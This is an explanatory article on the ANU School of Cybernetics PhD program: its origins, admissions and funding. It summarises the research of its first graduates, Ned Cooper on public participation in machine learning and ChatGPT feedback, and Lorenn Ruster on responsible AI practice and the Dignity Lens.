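# The PhD program of the ANU School of Cybernetics and its research on AI systems

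## How the program began, whom it admits and what it trains them for

The School of Cybernetics is a small school at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Its staff and students study what happens to new technologies, including AI systems, once people and organisations start to use them. The school teaches a one-year coursework degree, the Master of Applied Cybernetics. It also runs a PhD program, which began in July 2020 with five students. The school celebrated its first two PhD graduates in January 2026.

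Cybernetics is the study of how communication and feedback steer systems made up of people, machines and environments. Feedback means that the result of one action shapes the next. For example, a thermostat in a rented flat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the chosen temperature, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. If software does the comparing, the thermostat and heater make up a cyber-physical system, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. They also belong to a socio-technical system, which is a technology together with the people, organisations and rules that shape how it works. Here, that includes the tenant who pays the bill, the flatmate who keeps turning the dial up, the landlord who bought the cheapest heater, and the electricity tariff. Even if the thermostat works perfectly, the flat might still be cold because the tenant can't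 afford to run the heater.

Tuddenham (2026), in *What Cybernetics Actually Is (And Why It Matters Now)*, dates cybernetics to the 1940s and defines it to include how "we, as observers, take part in the systems we describe". In *The new cybernetics*, the ANU School of Cybernetics justifies its return to the field by arguing that AI grew partly out of cybernetics, and that one of the field's core ideas was that nobody can separate a technical system from the human and environmental systems that produced it.

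### A profession to be invented

The school began as the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Innovation Institute, or 3A Institute, which ANU set up in September 2017 with Data61, the data research arm of the national science agency CSIRO. Its first director was Genevieve Bell, a cultural anthropologist who had spent 18 years at the chipmaker Intel. According to The Canberra Times' *Australian National University announces artificial intelligence expansion*, she meant to "build a new applied science" within five years. She told the paper that computer science and engineering were two ways into AI, autonomous machinery and connected devices, and that there was room for another. She also said, "The good news is this has been done before."

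ANU said the institute would develop "a new range of certifications" and produce "a first wave of certified practitioners". This goes well beyond founding a research field, which people can do by publishing and teaching. A profession also needs some agreement about what its members know and a way for employers to tell who knows it, which is usually certification.

To define what these practitioners would know, the institute started from three groups of questions, which the ANU School of Cybernetics still sets out. Autonomy covers whether a system should run itself and how an autonomous system differs from an automated one. Agency concerns how far the system may act without a person's approval and who can override it. Assurance covers safety, regulation and the means of checking both. The staff later added interfaces (how people will know they are dealing with an AI system), indicators (what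 counts as success besides productivity) and intent (why the system exists and whom it serves). The questions don't include methods for answering them, which partly explains why the PhD program has had to borrow its methods from so many other disciplines.

The 3A Institute's *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020) traces the master's degree to the start of 2018, when Bell challenged her team to do more than theorise about responsible AI. The degree was an experiment, and its students were to help work out what the institute's "new branch of engineering" should look like. Sixteen students arrived in February 2019, with KPMG, Macquarie Group and Microsoft supporting the scholarships. In *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute*, Bell (2019) wrote that her team had no name for the field when it launched the degree and "just knew we needed to get started". She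 also wrote that the institute was starting work on professional standards.

After seven years, the new branch of engineering appears to have no certification scheme, external accreditation or professional body. In its 2027 application pack, *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, the ANU School of Cybernetics describes the master's degree as self-accredited and "not externally accredited". Australian universities normally approve their own degrees, but this one lacks the kind of additional approval that Engineers Australia gives to engineering degrees on behalf of working engineers.

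The school sells short courses that end with a credential. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2024 Pause* (2024) records that in 2024 it announced online training with Standards Australia on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. But others wrote that standard, and a course certificate does not license anyone to practise. The website menu on the ANU School of Cybernetics' *SnackPack Mason 11OCT22* (2022) also lists a "Cybernetic Practitioners Network". A network of graduates could grow into a professional body, though nothing suggests that this one sets standards or admits members by examination.

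In 2021 the institute became the School of Cybernetics, and its stated aim changed. The school now says its PhD candidates produce theses that "renew cybernetics for the present century". Renewing a discipline is a more ordinary aim for a PhD program than inventing a profession, and it can succeed without certifying anyone. The school says the institute's work led it to cybernetics as a framing, and there is some continuity. The six groups of questions remain, and the school still promises that its master's program will produce "a new generation of cybernetic practitioners", though it no longer uses the word "certified".

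### The pilot of 2020

The PhD program opened in the earlier period, on 27 July 2020, under social distancing. Its first candidates were Sam Backwell, Charlotte Bradley, Tom Chan, Danny Bettay and Kathy Reid, all from that first master's class of sixteen. The 3A Institute's *The 3Ai PhD sculpting a landscape of practice* describes a three-year plan with a shared first year. The candidates would read founding texts and current research methods from computer science, environmental science, the social sciences, engineering and the humanities. They would also study a framework that the institute's staff were still developing to explain existing cyber-physical systems and design new ones. Then they would write an agenda together for the new branch of engineering. They would work on actual systems only after that, both inside the institute and with outside partners.

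"We are not teaching our PhD candidates a field," the institute wrote, "we are creating a field". This asks a lot of a doctoral student. A PhD normally adds something to a subject whose questions and methods the examiners already know, and here five people had to help decide what the subject was before they could add to it. The institute even joked that they might come up with a name. (Within a year the school had taken one from the 1940s.)

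Three years from July 2020 would have ended in mid-2023, but none of the five was among the first graduates. *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026), published by the ANU School of Cybernetics, names these as Lorenn Ruster, who began her PhD in 2021 and studied responsible AI in small organisations, and Ned Cooper, who studied public participation in machine learning. At the end of 2024 the school still described Reid, Bradley and Bettay as PhD scholars. The pandemic, paid work, part-time study or the design of the pilot could each explain the delay, and the school has not said which did. ANU now describes the degree as a four-year one.

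### How a candidate gets in now

The ANU School of Cybernetics does not screen expressions of interest, and an application proceeds only if a supervisor supports it. Applicants today therefore start by reading the list of supervisors and writing to one whose concepts, methods or subject overlap with their project, though the match need not be exact.

The two then develop a research proposal of around four pages, which can take some months. It covers the research question, the work it builds on, why it matters, how the candidate will investigate it, and why the project belongs in this school. The school does not require a template, because computational projects and creative practice need different kinds of proposals. Applicants also need a strong honours or master's degree, or equivalent research experience, in any relevant discipline.

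For the following year's intake, international applicants have until 31 August and domestic applicants until 31 October. These are scholarship deadlines, and anyone with other funding can apply at any time. After the closing date ANU collects reports from the referees, and the proposed supervisor writes a statement on the applicant's record, research potential, technical readiness and project. A committee of the school then ranks every complete application on five criteria:

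- the quality of earlier research, such as a thesis
- prizes and awards
- publications, research experience and relevant professional experience
- the referees' reports
- the proposal, including its fit with the school and the supervisor

The school gives no weights for these. It sends its ranked list to the College of Systems and Society, the larger unit it belongs to, which divides the available scholarships among its schools. Once the school knows its share, it makes offers from the top of the list down. Most offers depend on a scholarship, such as the federal government's Research Training Program, so a decision made outside the school largely determines how many new candidates there are each year.

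The five criteria for ranking PhD applicants reward a fairly conventional academic record, with some room for professional experience. Applicants to the master's degree, by contrast, submit a "portfolio piece", which may be a poem or a piece of software, and the selectors look for flexibility, resilience and openness to calculated risk. There is also a scholarship for people who never took an undergraduate degree. Someone who entered the master's without a conventional academic record could struggle in the PhD ranking. The school encourages students who have not done a large research project to take the longer "Advanced" version of the master's, which adds a semester of independent research.

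### Supervision and the shared calendar

Every candidate has a panel of at least three supervisors. The primary supervisor and at least one associate come from the school, and the rest may come from elsewhere in ANU or from outside academia. Each year's intake goes through confirmation together at a small conference. Confirmation is the review at which a university decides whether a doctoral project is sound enough to continue. Everyone also presents work in progress at an annual offsite. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *6 months in the Director's chair* (2024) describes one held in August 2024 for PhD students and their supervisors. The school also holds seminars, skills sessions and a monthly morning tea, and the candidates run their own reading groups and writing sessions.

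The thesis can be a written work of up to 100,000 words under ANU's rules, a set of publications, a body of creative work or an artefact. Applicants need not choose a form at the start, and it can change as the project develops. An artefact suits the subject's history because early cyberneticians built things to find out how they behaved. W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that kept itself stable, and W. Grey Walter built robot tortoises.

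### Who may apply

ANU has published two different rules on whether PhD applicants need its Master of Applied Cybernetics. In May 2026, the university's course catalogue entry, *Doctor of Philosophy, School of Cybernetics*, still gave the original rule that entry "is only via the ANU Master of Applied Cybernetics", with a grade average of at least 6.0 on a seven-point scale. The school's director could recommend exemptions for people with a bachelor's degree and equivalent qualifications, experience or publications, provided the case aligned closely with the strategic priorities of ANU and the school. By July 2026, the school was telling applicants that the master's is "one path into the PhD, but it is not a requirement".

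The school's version is very probably in force, since the school runs the annual round, ranks the applicants and makes the offers, and its account of that round is detailed and recent. The catalogue seems to be out of date. ANU's *Master of Philosophy, School of Cybernetics*, the entry for a shorter research degree, still had the master's-only wording on 19 August 2026. The two rules would be compatible if the director now exempts every outsider whom the committee ranks highly enough, but that would have the same effect as changing the rule.

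The grade requirement in the old rule did little to limit entry. *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, a critical article in the student newspaper Woroni, reports figures that an anonymous whistleblower gave to the Australian Financial Review. By those figures, 91 percent of grades in the master's between 2019 and 2024 were high distinctions, 7 percent were distinctions and 2 percent were credits. ANU counts those grades as 7, 6 and 5, so the average is about 6.9. If courses had equal weight, a student would need more credits than high distinctions to fall below 6.0. ANU told the newspaper that small cohorts often have higher grades. The main barrier was admission to the master's, which takes at most 20 people a year.

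The old rule gave candidates a common background. Everyone admitted under it without an exemption had spent a full-time year in Canberra taking the same courses, where they learned to frame questions about a system, built cyber-physical systems in a lab and worked through case studies. A lawyer would have written some Python, and an engineer would have read some anthropology. Candidates in the pilot then shared a second year, with a reading list and a joint agenda. The catalogue still calls the program "cohort-based, and team taught".

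A new candidate may now arrive with none of this. The school says its candidates are "a cohort, not a collection of people working alone", and the conference and the offsite partly support that claim. But candidates now mostly share scheduled events like these. The school no longer describes a common first-year syllabus, and the reading groups that candidates run themselves don't replace the training that earlier cohorts shared.

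This arrangement may well be better for a research school. It can draw on far more people than twenty master's graduates a year, and a candidate who starts from a supervisor's expertise is less likely to spend a year deciding what the field is. But it is a loss for a would-be profession, because a common training was the nearest thing the program had to an agreed body of knowledge. The master's continues, and it has passed "a thorough review", according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025). The new arrangement is too recent to have shaped any finished thesis.

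### Money, places and supervisors

ANU's Florence McKenzie Supplementary Scholarship, named after Australia's first female electrical engineer, is still described in terms of the old ambition, as funding for "a PhD program in the New Branch of Engineering". Under its 2022 conditions, the school may make up to ten awards a year. Each award tops up a basic stipend that the candidate must already hold and adds a yearly sum for research costs, for three years with a possible six-month extension. Candidates who meet the conditions qualify automatically, without applying.

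Those conditions are fairly strict. Holders must be in Canberra at least four days a week for the first year, or until ANU approves their proposal if that comes sooner, and three days a week for the last two semesters. They do an unpaid internship in the second year. They also assign the intellectual property in their work to ANU, which is a real drawback for anyone whose thesis is something they built. ANU may withdraw the money if a holder's project "deviates from the aims of the program", which is awkward because those aims have since changed.

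It is unclear whether the school still makes these awards. ANU listed them on a college page in May 2026, but that page was at least partly out of date, since it still listed Bell as the university's vice-chancellor, a post she had left the previous September. The school's guidance for applicants does not mention the awards.

The program is small. The newspaper Woroni counted 15 PhD students and 28 academic staff in 2025. ANU asked for the article to be retracted, and in January 2026 Woroni amended it because an earlier version gave too little context for the staffing ratio and some other claims. By then ANU was well into Renew ANU, a university-wide restructuring that began in late 2024 with a projected deficit of more than A$200 million.

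The restructuring could have affected doctoral candidates in two ways, first through competition for scholarships. ANU's *VC's staff update* proposed renaming the college that contains the school and adding three units to it: the Mathematical Sciences Institute, the environment-focused Fenner School and a science communication centre. The new name has taken effect. If the units joined as proposed, the school's applicants now compete with theirs for the college's scholarship pool, though the pool may also have grown.

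Budget cuts could also affect admissions through the loss of staff. ANU's *FAQs* (2025) stated that the college would meet its 2025 budget through vacancies, retirements and attrition, and ANU's *Change Proposals and Consultation* (2025) confirms that the college had no formal change plan. Many staff could still leave this way. College staff asked Woroni to point out that the school had taken substantial budget cuts, and *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*, in the higher education newsletter The Hare Report, reported that one category of staff had fallen from 20 full-time equivalents to 8. None of these sources gives the number of doctoral places before or after the cuts, so any effect on admissions remains a guess.

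Supervisor availability is the better-documented limit on admissions. In September 2026 the ANU School of Cybernetics listed 17 supervisors, of whom six were freely available to lead a new project, seven had limited room and four could only join a supervisory panel. Several work directly on AI. Gabriela Ferraro is a computer scientist who specialises in language technology and machine learning. Ben Swift works on machine learning and AI education, and offers a PhD project on teaching people to build a language model with pen, paper and dice. Sungyeon Hong, who trained in mathematics and physics, studies how meaning shifts when AI mediates communication. Safiya Okai-Ugbaje works on educational technology and responsible innovation. Angie Abdilla, who is available only for panels, develops Indigenous protocols for AI. Chris Danta traces the fear of AI back to nineteenth-century writers such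 as Samuel Butler and George Eliot.

The list is unusual for a school whose predecessor set out to found a branch of engineering. Only a handful of the 17 build or train software systems, and none has the technical safety of AI models, such as alignment or interpretability, as a stated subject. Far more study how people use, govern and imagine technology, through interviews, fieldwork, workshops and archives.

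## Ned Cooper: how the public takes part in building machine learning

Ned Cooper, one of the school's first two PhD graduates, studied what happens when developers ask other people to help build AI. He had trained as a lawyer and spent almost a decade working on technology infrastructure and human rights law. His thesis is about machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Participatory machine learning brings in the people who will use a system or live with its effects. A team building a diagnostic tool might ask doctors to label scans, or ask patients whether they want the tool.

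Those requests are very different, but developers can call both participation. Data & Society's *Shaping AI Systems By Shifting Power* lists activities that go by that name, from labelling data to citizens' juries and community organising. Critics worry about "participation-washing", in which developers invite people to contribute and present this as public influence, but make all the real decisions themselves. Cooper's *Reimagining Participation in Machine Learning Research and Development* (2025) takes the term from *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022). *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes participation as something that could empower people but carries a similar risk of co-optation.

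Cooper's thesis contains four studies, which he and his co-authors also released as papers between 2022 and 2024. The studies start with small community projects and end with ChatGPT.

### Who chooses the problem

In *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research* (2022), Cooper, Horne and colleagues asked how computing researchers describe their work with communities. They searched five databases for peer-reviewed papers in English from January 2000 to July 2021. Of the 1,397 texts they found, they kept 47 in which community members had helped to develop a technology. The projects produced apps, websites, robots and air-quality monitors, so the review covers much more than machine learning. Two of them then coded the papers and grouped the results into seven themes, from choosing a community partner to maintaining the relationship afterwards.

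In 34 of the 47 projects, the researchers built relationships with community members before the research activities began. But the researchers mostly identified the problem themselves in 33 projects, and relied on the community to do so in only 14. Communities had more say later on. Participants helped think up ideas in 44 projects and shared control over planning and data collection in 33, though only four papers described shared control over analysing the data.

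These two stages matter because they determine what the project is for and what people conclude from it. For example, residents might help choose where to put air-quality sensors when they really wanted fewer trucks.

The figures come from what researchers reported, and some may have shared more control than they wrote about. The review also left out anything that communities published themselves. Still, Cooper and colleagues think the pattern calls for structural reform. They criticize the research system, not individual researchers. For example, it's hard for researchers to let a community choose the problem if a funder wants to know the outcome in advance.

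### The people in the middle

For the second study, Cooper and Alexandra Zafiroglu, Cooper's supervisor, interviewed people who run participatory machine learning projects (*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, 2024). Cooper and Zafiroglu call these people participation brokers. Brokers help decide who takes part, and they turn participants' contributions into inputs for a model.

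The researchers wanted to know whom brokers include, at which stages, and what happens to the contributions. They contacted 34 people, starting with authors from a 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning and then people those authors recommended. Eighteen agreed to hour-long interviews, held between November 2022 and mid-2023. Ten of their projects were in academia, five in civil society, two in industry and one in government. Seven of the 18 projects were outside North America and Europe.

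The main difficulty was translating people's descriptions of their lives into the fixed format a model needs. One broker had to teach participants that the data would be "rubbish" unless they recorded objects in several locations and kinds of lighting. Other brokers found that participants came to a labelling session wanting to discuss their own problems, and became frustrated when the conversation narrowed to the categories a model could use.

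Brokers also struggled to involve people who would never use a system but would feel its effects. "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development," one said. Some doubted that such people needed to be involved. Several brokers began projects by demonstrating a model, since few participants could picture what machine learning might do for them. A demonstration helps people join in, but also makes it harder for them to conclude that they don't need machine learning.

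Participants had real power in some projects in the Global South, where local experts tested a model and decided whether it was good enough to use.

Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects that other researchers admired, so the difficulties they found are probably at least as common in other projects. But they didn't interview any participants. Brokers can report that participants were frustrated, but they aren't a reliable source on whether participants felt they had any power.

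### What a thumbs-up button can express

ChatGPT's users don't have a broker and contribute mainly by rating its answers. In the third study, *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) use the concept of affordances to examine what those ratings allow users to contribute. Affordances are the actions that the design of an object or interface allows, encourages or prevents. For example, a door with a flat metal plate lets people push it but gives them nothing to pull.

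They use Jenny Davis's version of the idea. Davis describes six degrees of pressure that a design can put on people, instead of asking whether it permits something. The pressure also varies between people, depending on what they notice, what they can do and their social position.

| Davis's term | ChatGPT's feedback features, May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Request | Feedback on whether an answer is helpful, honest and harmless |
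| Demand | Using the chatbot before giving any feedback |
| Encourage | Thumbs up or down, ratings of a regenerated answer, comments on performance |
| Discourage | Feedback from groups, discussion among users |
| Refuse | Changing feedback later |
| Allow | Discussion elsewhere, such as on social media |

Suppose a history teacher asks ChatGPT to explain a treaty, likes the answer and presses the thumbs-up button. OpenAI learns that one user liked one answer. It can use many such ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer uses people's judgements to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used feedback on false answers, together with other data, to make GPT-4 invent facts less often than GPT-3.5.

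Suppose thirty teachers at her school agree that ChatGPT has ruined homework, and they want OpenAI to warn schools before its next release. Their complaint isn't about any particular answer, and better essays make their problem worse. If all thirty press thumbs-down, OpenAI receives thirty low ratings of different essays. The button gives them no way to show that they agree, work out a shared demand or ask for a reply. One of them could type the demand into the comment box, but OpenAI would receive it as one person's comment on one essay. A colleague who refuses to use ChatGPT couldn't use the comment box.

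In May 2023, the authors surveyed 526 ChatGPT users about how they used these features, recruiting them through social media, online forums and the paid survey platform Prolific. Seventy-six percent had used the thumbs, 63 percent had rated a regenerated answer and 29 percent had written a comment. The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to improve the system. Raising social or ethical concerns was the least common of the listed motives. Only 11 percent of the 152 had heard back from OpenAI.

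Cooper and Zafiroglu think the design of the features led people to focus on performance. That is plausible, but their survey, which they call exploratory, can't establish it. The comment window had checkboxes based on "helpful, honest, and harmless", so it did prompt people to think about harm. Perhaps users notice wrong answers more often than unfair ones. The sample also leaned towards people who would care about performance, since over three quarters were aged 18 to 34 and 41 percent had previously used AI or data science tools in more than a basic way. A better test would give similar users two different feedback designs and compare what they wrote.

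The percentages are also old, from a time when about 15 percent of American adults had tried ChatGPT. When the authors checked the interface again in May 2024, a thumbs-down led to a set of ready-made categories instead of an empty text box, and OpenAI sometimes asked users to choose between two answers. Both changes made feedback easier to process, but neither let people give feedback as a group. The example of the teachers applies to any chatbot that still collects feedback like this, but the survey results shouldn't be taken to describe users in late 2026.

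### Three events around ChatGPT

Wang, Cooper and Eby (2023) were interested in problems like the one the teachers raised. In *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence*, they asked what developers miss when they evaluate a chatbot one user at a time. They used media coverage from March to May 2023 to analyse three "disruptive events", in which a new system stops people from handling a problem in the usual way.

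The first began when ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was actually the whistleblower. His lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice, the first step towards what would have been Australia's first defamation suit over an AI system's output. He later dropped the case. OpenAI made ChatGPT return an error message when people asked about him, but it could still give false information about his role when asked about the bribery scandal.

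The second was the rush in universities to detect AI-written essays. OpenAI's own detector caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. If AI had written 20 out of 100 essays, the detector would catch about five of them and wrongly flag about seven of the 80 written by students. Other research found that detectors often misclassified writing by non-native English speakers.

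In the third, three Samsung engineers put confidential material into ChatGPT, including source code, and the company then banned it.

Wang and colleagues argue that in all three cases, people and organisations with more resources could cope better. A mayor can hire lawyers more easily than a job applicant whose prospective employer has read something false about them. A large company can build a private chatbot, while a small one may have to accept the risk or go without.

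The authors chose widely covered events and deliberately emphasised harms. Their analysis therefore identifies problems that ratings of single answers would miss, but it does not show how common those problems are.

### From relationship to procedure

Cooper argues mainly that the nature of participation changes as systems grow. In a small project, researchers and community members know each other, so either side can point out halfway through that the plan is wrong. Researchers in 31 of the 47 reviewed projects reported that they had to adapt their methods. Once people's contributions have to go into a model, a broker converts what they say into a fixed format, and some of it gets lost. When a company releases one chatbot to millions of people, it gives everyone the same buttons and sets the terms of participation, which people could renegotiate in a small project. Cooper adds that universities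 and companies reward technical expertise more than knowledge of a community, so the people with less power lose more of it as the formats become more rigid.

Size may not be the cause of the clear difference between the two ends of this range. None of the studies followed a single system as it grew. The small projects came mostly from researchers and the large system came from a company, so commercial ownership might explain as much of the difference as scale does. The review also shows that people can have a relationship without much power, since far more projects built relationships than let the community identify the problem.

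Companies with very large systems have also tried more than buttons. Anthropic has experimented with public deliberation on a constitution for its model Claude, and Meta has held community forums on rules for generative AI. Cooper and Zafiroglu object that participants discuss only how a model should answer and have no say over earlier stages of development. The objection is fair, but it concerns what companies are willing to let people decide, and a company with only a thousand users could be just as unwilling.

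### Two untried remedies

For projects with a particular community, Cooper wants funders, evaluators and publishers to value relationships and local knowledge as highly as technical contributions, and brokers to become advocates for the community. For large systems, he proposes "productive contestation", in which people who share a concern about a language model form collectives. These collectives could challenge the model's outputs, the politics of its development and where companies deploy it, without needing to reach a consensus first.

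The case for the first remedy is reasonably good. Brokers described the incentives that hindered them, and the review found results that such incentives would produce. But none of the four studies tested a new funding rule or publication format. Researchers could start with the US National Science Foundation's Smart and Connected Communities program, which encourages researchers to define problems together with communities, and check whether communities have more control in its projects than in others.

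Turning brokers into advocates is harder to defend on this evidence. Many brokers work for the organisation building the system and might have to choose between their employer and the community. Communities also disagree among themselves. The interviews didn't include participants, so they can't show whether participants want brokers to speak for them.

Productive contestation has the least support, because no collective in the four studies challenged a language model and got it changed. Hood came closest, but he was an individual with lawyers, and he won only a narrow fix. Cooper's claim in the thesis abstract that tightly formatted participation "prevents collective action" is also stronger than the finding of the ChatGPT study, which was only that the interface discouraged it. About a fifth of respondents in that study had shared feedback on other platforms.

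Participatory design, the older practice behind much of this work, began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted a say in how employers introduced computers. Those unions could bargain with employers, but a group of chatbot users would need some other leverage, perhaps through regulators or large customers, before a company had to listen.

More recent evidence supports part of the idea. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) examines how users of AI companions in China responded to disruption during a change in national regulation. Users shared export tools, tutorials and technical advice, but argued over whether to move to other services, whom to target and what tactics to use. So people do organise around a shared concern about chatbots, and can help each other without agreeing. The study doesn't establish that they ran a unified campaign, or what they did afterwards.

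### Cybernetics, Google and Cornell

Cybernetics supplies a useful distinction in the paper on ChatGPT's feedback features, though the thesis abstract doesn't mention the field and Cooper presented the first two studies at a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Feedback ordinarily means someone's opinion of how a thing performed, but in cybernetics it means a loop like a thermostat's. A thumbs-up becomes part of such a loop if OpenAI trains on it. A long argument on Reddit may contain far more thought, but Cooper and Zafiroglu could see no clear route from there into development.

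This suggests checking for participation-washing by tracing whether a contribution changes anything. That check isn't sufficient, though, because a thumbs-up can change a system without giving the person who gave it any say in what the system is for.

Cooper also worked at Google. ANU traces the systematic review to his master's project, which led to a collaboration with the company, and five of the paper's seven authors listed Google affiliations. He later worked part time for Google in Sydney. According to *Ned Cooper*, a profile by MINT Lab, a research group he was affiliated with, he was a student researcher at Google during his PhD and worked on speech and language technology for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander languages.

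His job is relevant to his criticism of ChatGPT, which competes with Google's chatbot. The paper on feedback features describes a Google consultation process as an exception to the industry's habit of seeking consensus. It also notes that Google's chatbot had feedback buttons much like ChatGPT's. Government and ANU scholarships supported his work on the interviews and the three events.

Cooper is now a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University's DesignAI lab. The ANU School of Cybernetics says his work at the lab covers human–AI interaction design and AI governance, with a focus on mental health and wellbeing.

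## Lorenn Ruster: responsible AI in small organisations

Lorenn Ruster, one of the school's first two PhD graduates, along with Cooper, worked with founders and data scientists in small organisations who wanted to build or use AI responsibly but weren't sure how. They controlled their systems, unlike the people Cooper studied, who wanted a say in systems that somebody else controlled. Ruster had spent a decade in consulting and had also worked for a solar energy company in Uganda.

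These organisations didn't make high-risk products such as medical devices or biometric systems, so they had few legal duties specific to AI. In the ANU School of Cybernetics' *PhD Spotlight*, Ruster explains that they must follow ordinary privacy and consumer law and may have to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, but "they're not obligated to do much beyond that". A company selling a chatbot that takes bookings for dentists could obey all of these rules even if the chatbot made nervous patients feel stupid for asking questions.

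Ruster distinguishes protective responsibility, which means preventing harm and putting it right afterwards, from proactive responsibility, which means trying to bring about something good. For the company, keeping patients' details secure and letting them correct a wrong booking would be protective, while asking nervous patients to help design the chatbot would be proactive. The two overlap, since the patients' advice might also prevent harm, but a team that only looks for things that could go wrong may never think to ask them. In the 2025 conference paper *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster defines responsible AI to include both benefiting people and the environment and minimising the risk of negative consequences.

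Ruster's thesis, *Prototyping Proactive Responsible AI Practices*, argues that protective responsibility is necessary but not enough. ANU has restricted access to the full text until 10 December 2026, but Ruster has published much of the research as papers.

### Research by taking part

Ruster uses design intervention research, in which the researcher builds something with the people she studies and learns from what happens when they use it. "I'm not just observing, or interviewing, or analysing documents," she told the school. She built ways of working, which she calls prototypes because she and the organisations kept changing them.

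Ruster worked with five entrepreneurial organisations that were already committed to responsible practice. Some had sought her out. The work produced three prototypes: a process for making pledges, a framework called the Dignity Lens, and a set of habits for reflecting on decisions.

### Pledges a tiny company can keep

Ruster developed pledge-making over about 18 months with a start-up of three or four people. The start-up had some general values but hadn't decided what they meant for AI. The founders worried that if they copied a bigger company's list of principles, they would be publishing commitments they didn't know how to keep. That would have been responsibility-washing, which is related to the participation-washing that Cooper discusses.

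Instead, they used thought experiments to work out what they could plausibly promise. For example, suppose the founders of a start-up want to pledge that a person will check every answer their product gives. They can do this for 50 customers, but if an investor wants them to reach 50,000, they will have to hire checkers, refuse the money or break the pledge. It's better to find this out before publishing the pledge.

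*How to Operationalize Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Ruster and Daniell, 2025) draws on work with two organisations to set out a five-phase process for writing pledges and building them into an organisation's routines. Katherine Daniell was one of Ruster's supervisors. The process probably produces more realistic commitments than copying a list, but it is slow, and many start-ups will change their product or run out of money within 18 months.

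### From government documents to the Dignity Lens

The Dignity Lens is for organisations that have already chosen dignity as one of their principles, while pledge-making is for those that haven't chosen their principles. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Looking at government AI Ethics instruments through a dignity lens*, the lens began as Ruster's final project for the school's master's degree. She and Thea Snow of the Centre for Public Impact, which advises governments, spent three months analysing the AI ethics documents of Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

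The Australian and Canadian documents didn't mention dignity, and the British one mentioned it once, in its text on fairness. This is weak evidence of neglect, because a government can protect people's dignity without using the word. The Centre for Public Impact's *Exploring the role of dignity in government AI Ethics instruments* also found that the three governments concentrated on protective measures and did much less to promote dignity, which is the more informative of its two main findings. Ruster and Snow called this emphasis "out of balance". That judgement assumes an ethics document should do both, but a government might reasonably use the document to prevent harm and other policies to promote dignity.

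In *Applying a dignity lens to government AI Ethics instruments*, Snow and Ruster define dignity as people's inherent value and vulnerability. They divide it into ten elements taken from Donna Hicks, a specialist in conflict resolution. These include acceptance of identity, inclusion, safety, fairness, recognition and the benefit of the doubt. For each element, someone using the lens looks for actions that prevent violations, remedy them or promote dignity. A government concerned about discrimination could enforce the law against it (prevention), let people challenge an algorithm's decisions (remedy) and hire staff from different backgrounds (promotion).

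The first software Ruster tried the lens on was CLASSIEfier, which labels grant applications so that people can see where grant money goes in Australia. It belongs to SmartyGrants, a grant-management platform run by the social enterprise Our Community. Paola Oliva-Altamirano, Our Community's data science director, had already built the tool and wanted to know whether her team had done the right thing.

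According to SmartyGrants' *The ethics of automated classification*, the team had faced decisions about confidentiality, acceptable accuracy, bias, and how far to involve the people who owned or understood the data. Ruster and Oliva-Altamirano used the lens to review these decisions. During the review, Ruster added the stages of AI development to the lens so that a team could see at which stage it had considered each element.

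### One decision, step by step

One decision about a tool like CLASSIEfier is who may change a label. Suppose a Deaf theatre company applies for money to stage a play, and the software labels the project as a disability service. The company doesn't lose the grant, because grantmakers use the labels for analysis and reporting. But the statistics now describe the company as a disability service, which it doesn't consider itself to be.

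The team would first place the decision at a stage of development, here the tool's use after release, and then choose the relevant elements, which clearly include acceptance of identity. *The Ten Essential Elements of Dignity*, a summary of Hicks's list, includes disability among the things that may be at the core of who someone is. The team would then consider the three kinds of action. It could prevent some errors by testing the software on applications from Deaf organisations. It could remedy the others by letting the theatre company correct its label. It could promote dignity by asking Deaf organisations to help write the categories.

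Ruster (2022) reports in *The ethics of automated classification* that Oliva-Altamirano took the question "the dignity of whom?" from the exercise. The theatre company wants to describe itself, while the grantmaker wants labels that mean the same thing across thousands of applications. SmartyGrants lets grantmakers, and applicants with permission, override CLASSIEfier's labels. The lens can't settle whether that is fair, but it gives the team a reason to discuss it and a place to record the answer.

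Oliva-Altamirano also said the work would have gone faster if she'd had the framework from the start. Teams can easily change a design before they build it, but after release they may mostly be able to explain what they did.

### Wiki pages and task tickets

In *The Dignity Lens*, Ruster, Oliva-Altamirano and Daniell (2025) describe how the framework developed across three organisational settings and how the latest organisation began to use it every day. Its data science team gave the lens a page on its internal wiki and created tickets for it in Jira, the software that tracks the team's tasks. This was a simple but clever change, because a ticket stays on the list until somebody deals with it, so a busy developer is less likely to forget the general commitment to dignity.

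One data scientist who reviewed a product this way used the ideas of recognition, acknowledgement and acceptance of identity to consider how the team could involve stakeholders more meaningfully in the next version. The data scientist also considered whether the design gave people the benefit of the doubt, which led to further ideas for that version.

In the thesis abstract, Ruster reports that a seven-person data science team now uses the lens in its operations. She doesn't name the team, but it is almost certainly Oliva-Altamirano's. In *SmartyGrants a case study in keeping AI tools human*, an article for the company's own website, Schulz (2026) reports that staff are now allowed to delay a release if necessary. That permission may matter more than the framework, since a team that finds a problem just before a release can't do much about it if the date is fixed.

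In its *AI Transparency Statement* (2026), SmartyGrants also promises an ethical review of every AI feature using the Dignity Lens, followed by a separate assessment of privacy and data protection risks. The company says it will not proceed with features that fail the ethical review. This is a stronger commitment than a wiki page, but rejecting features is a protective use of the lens, which Ruster designed to be proactive as well.

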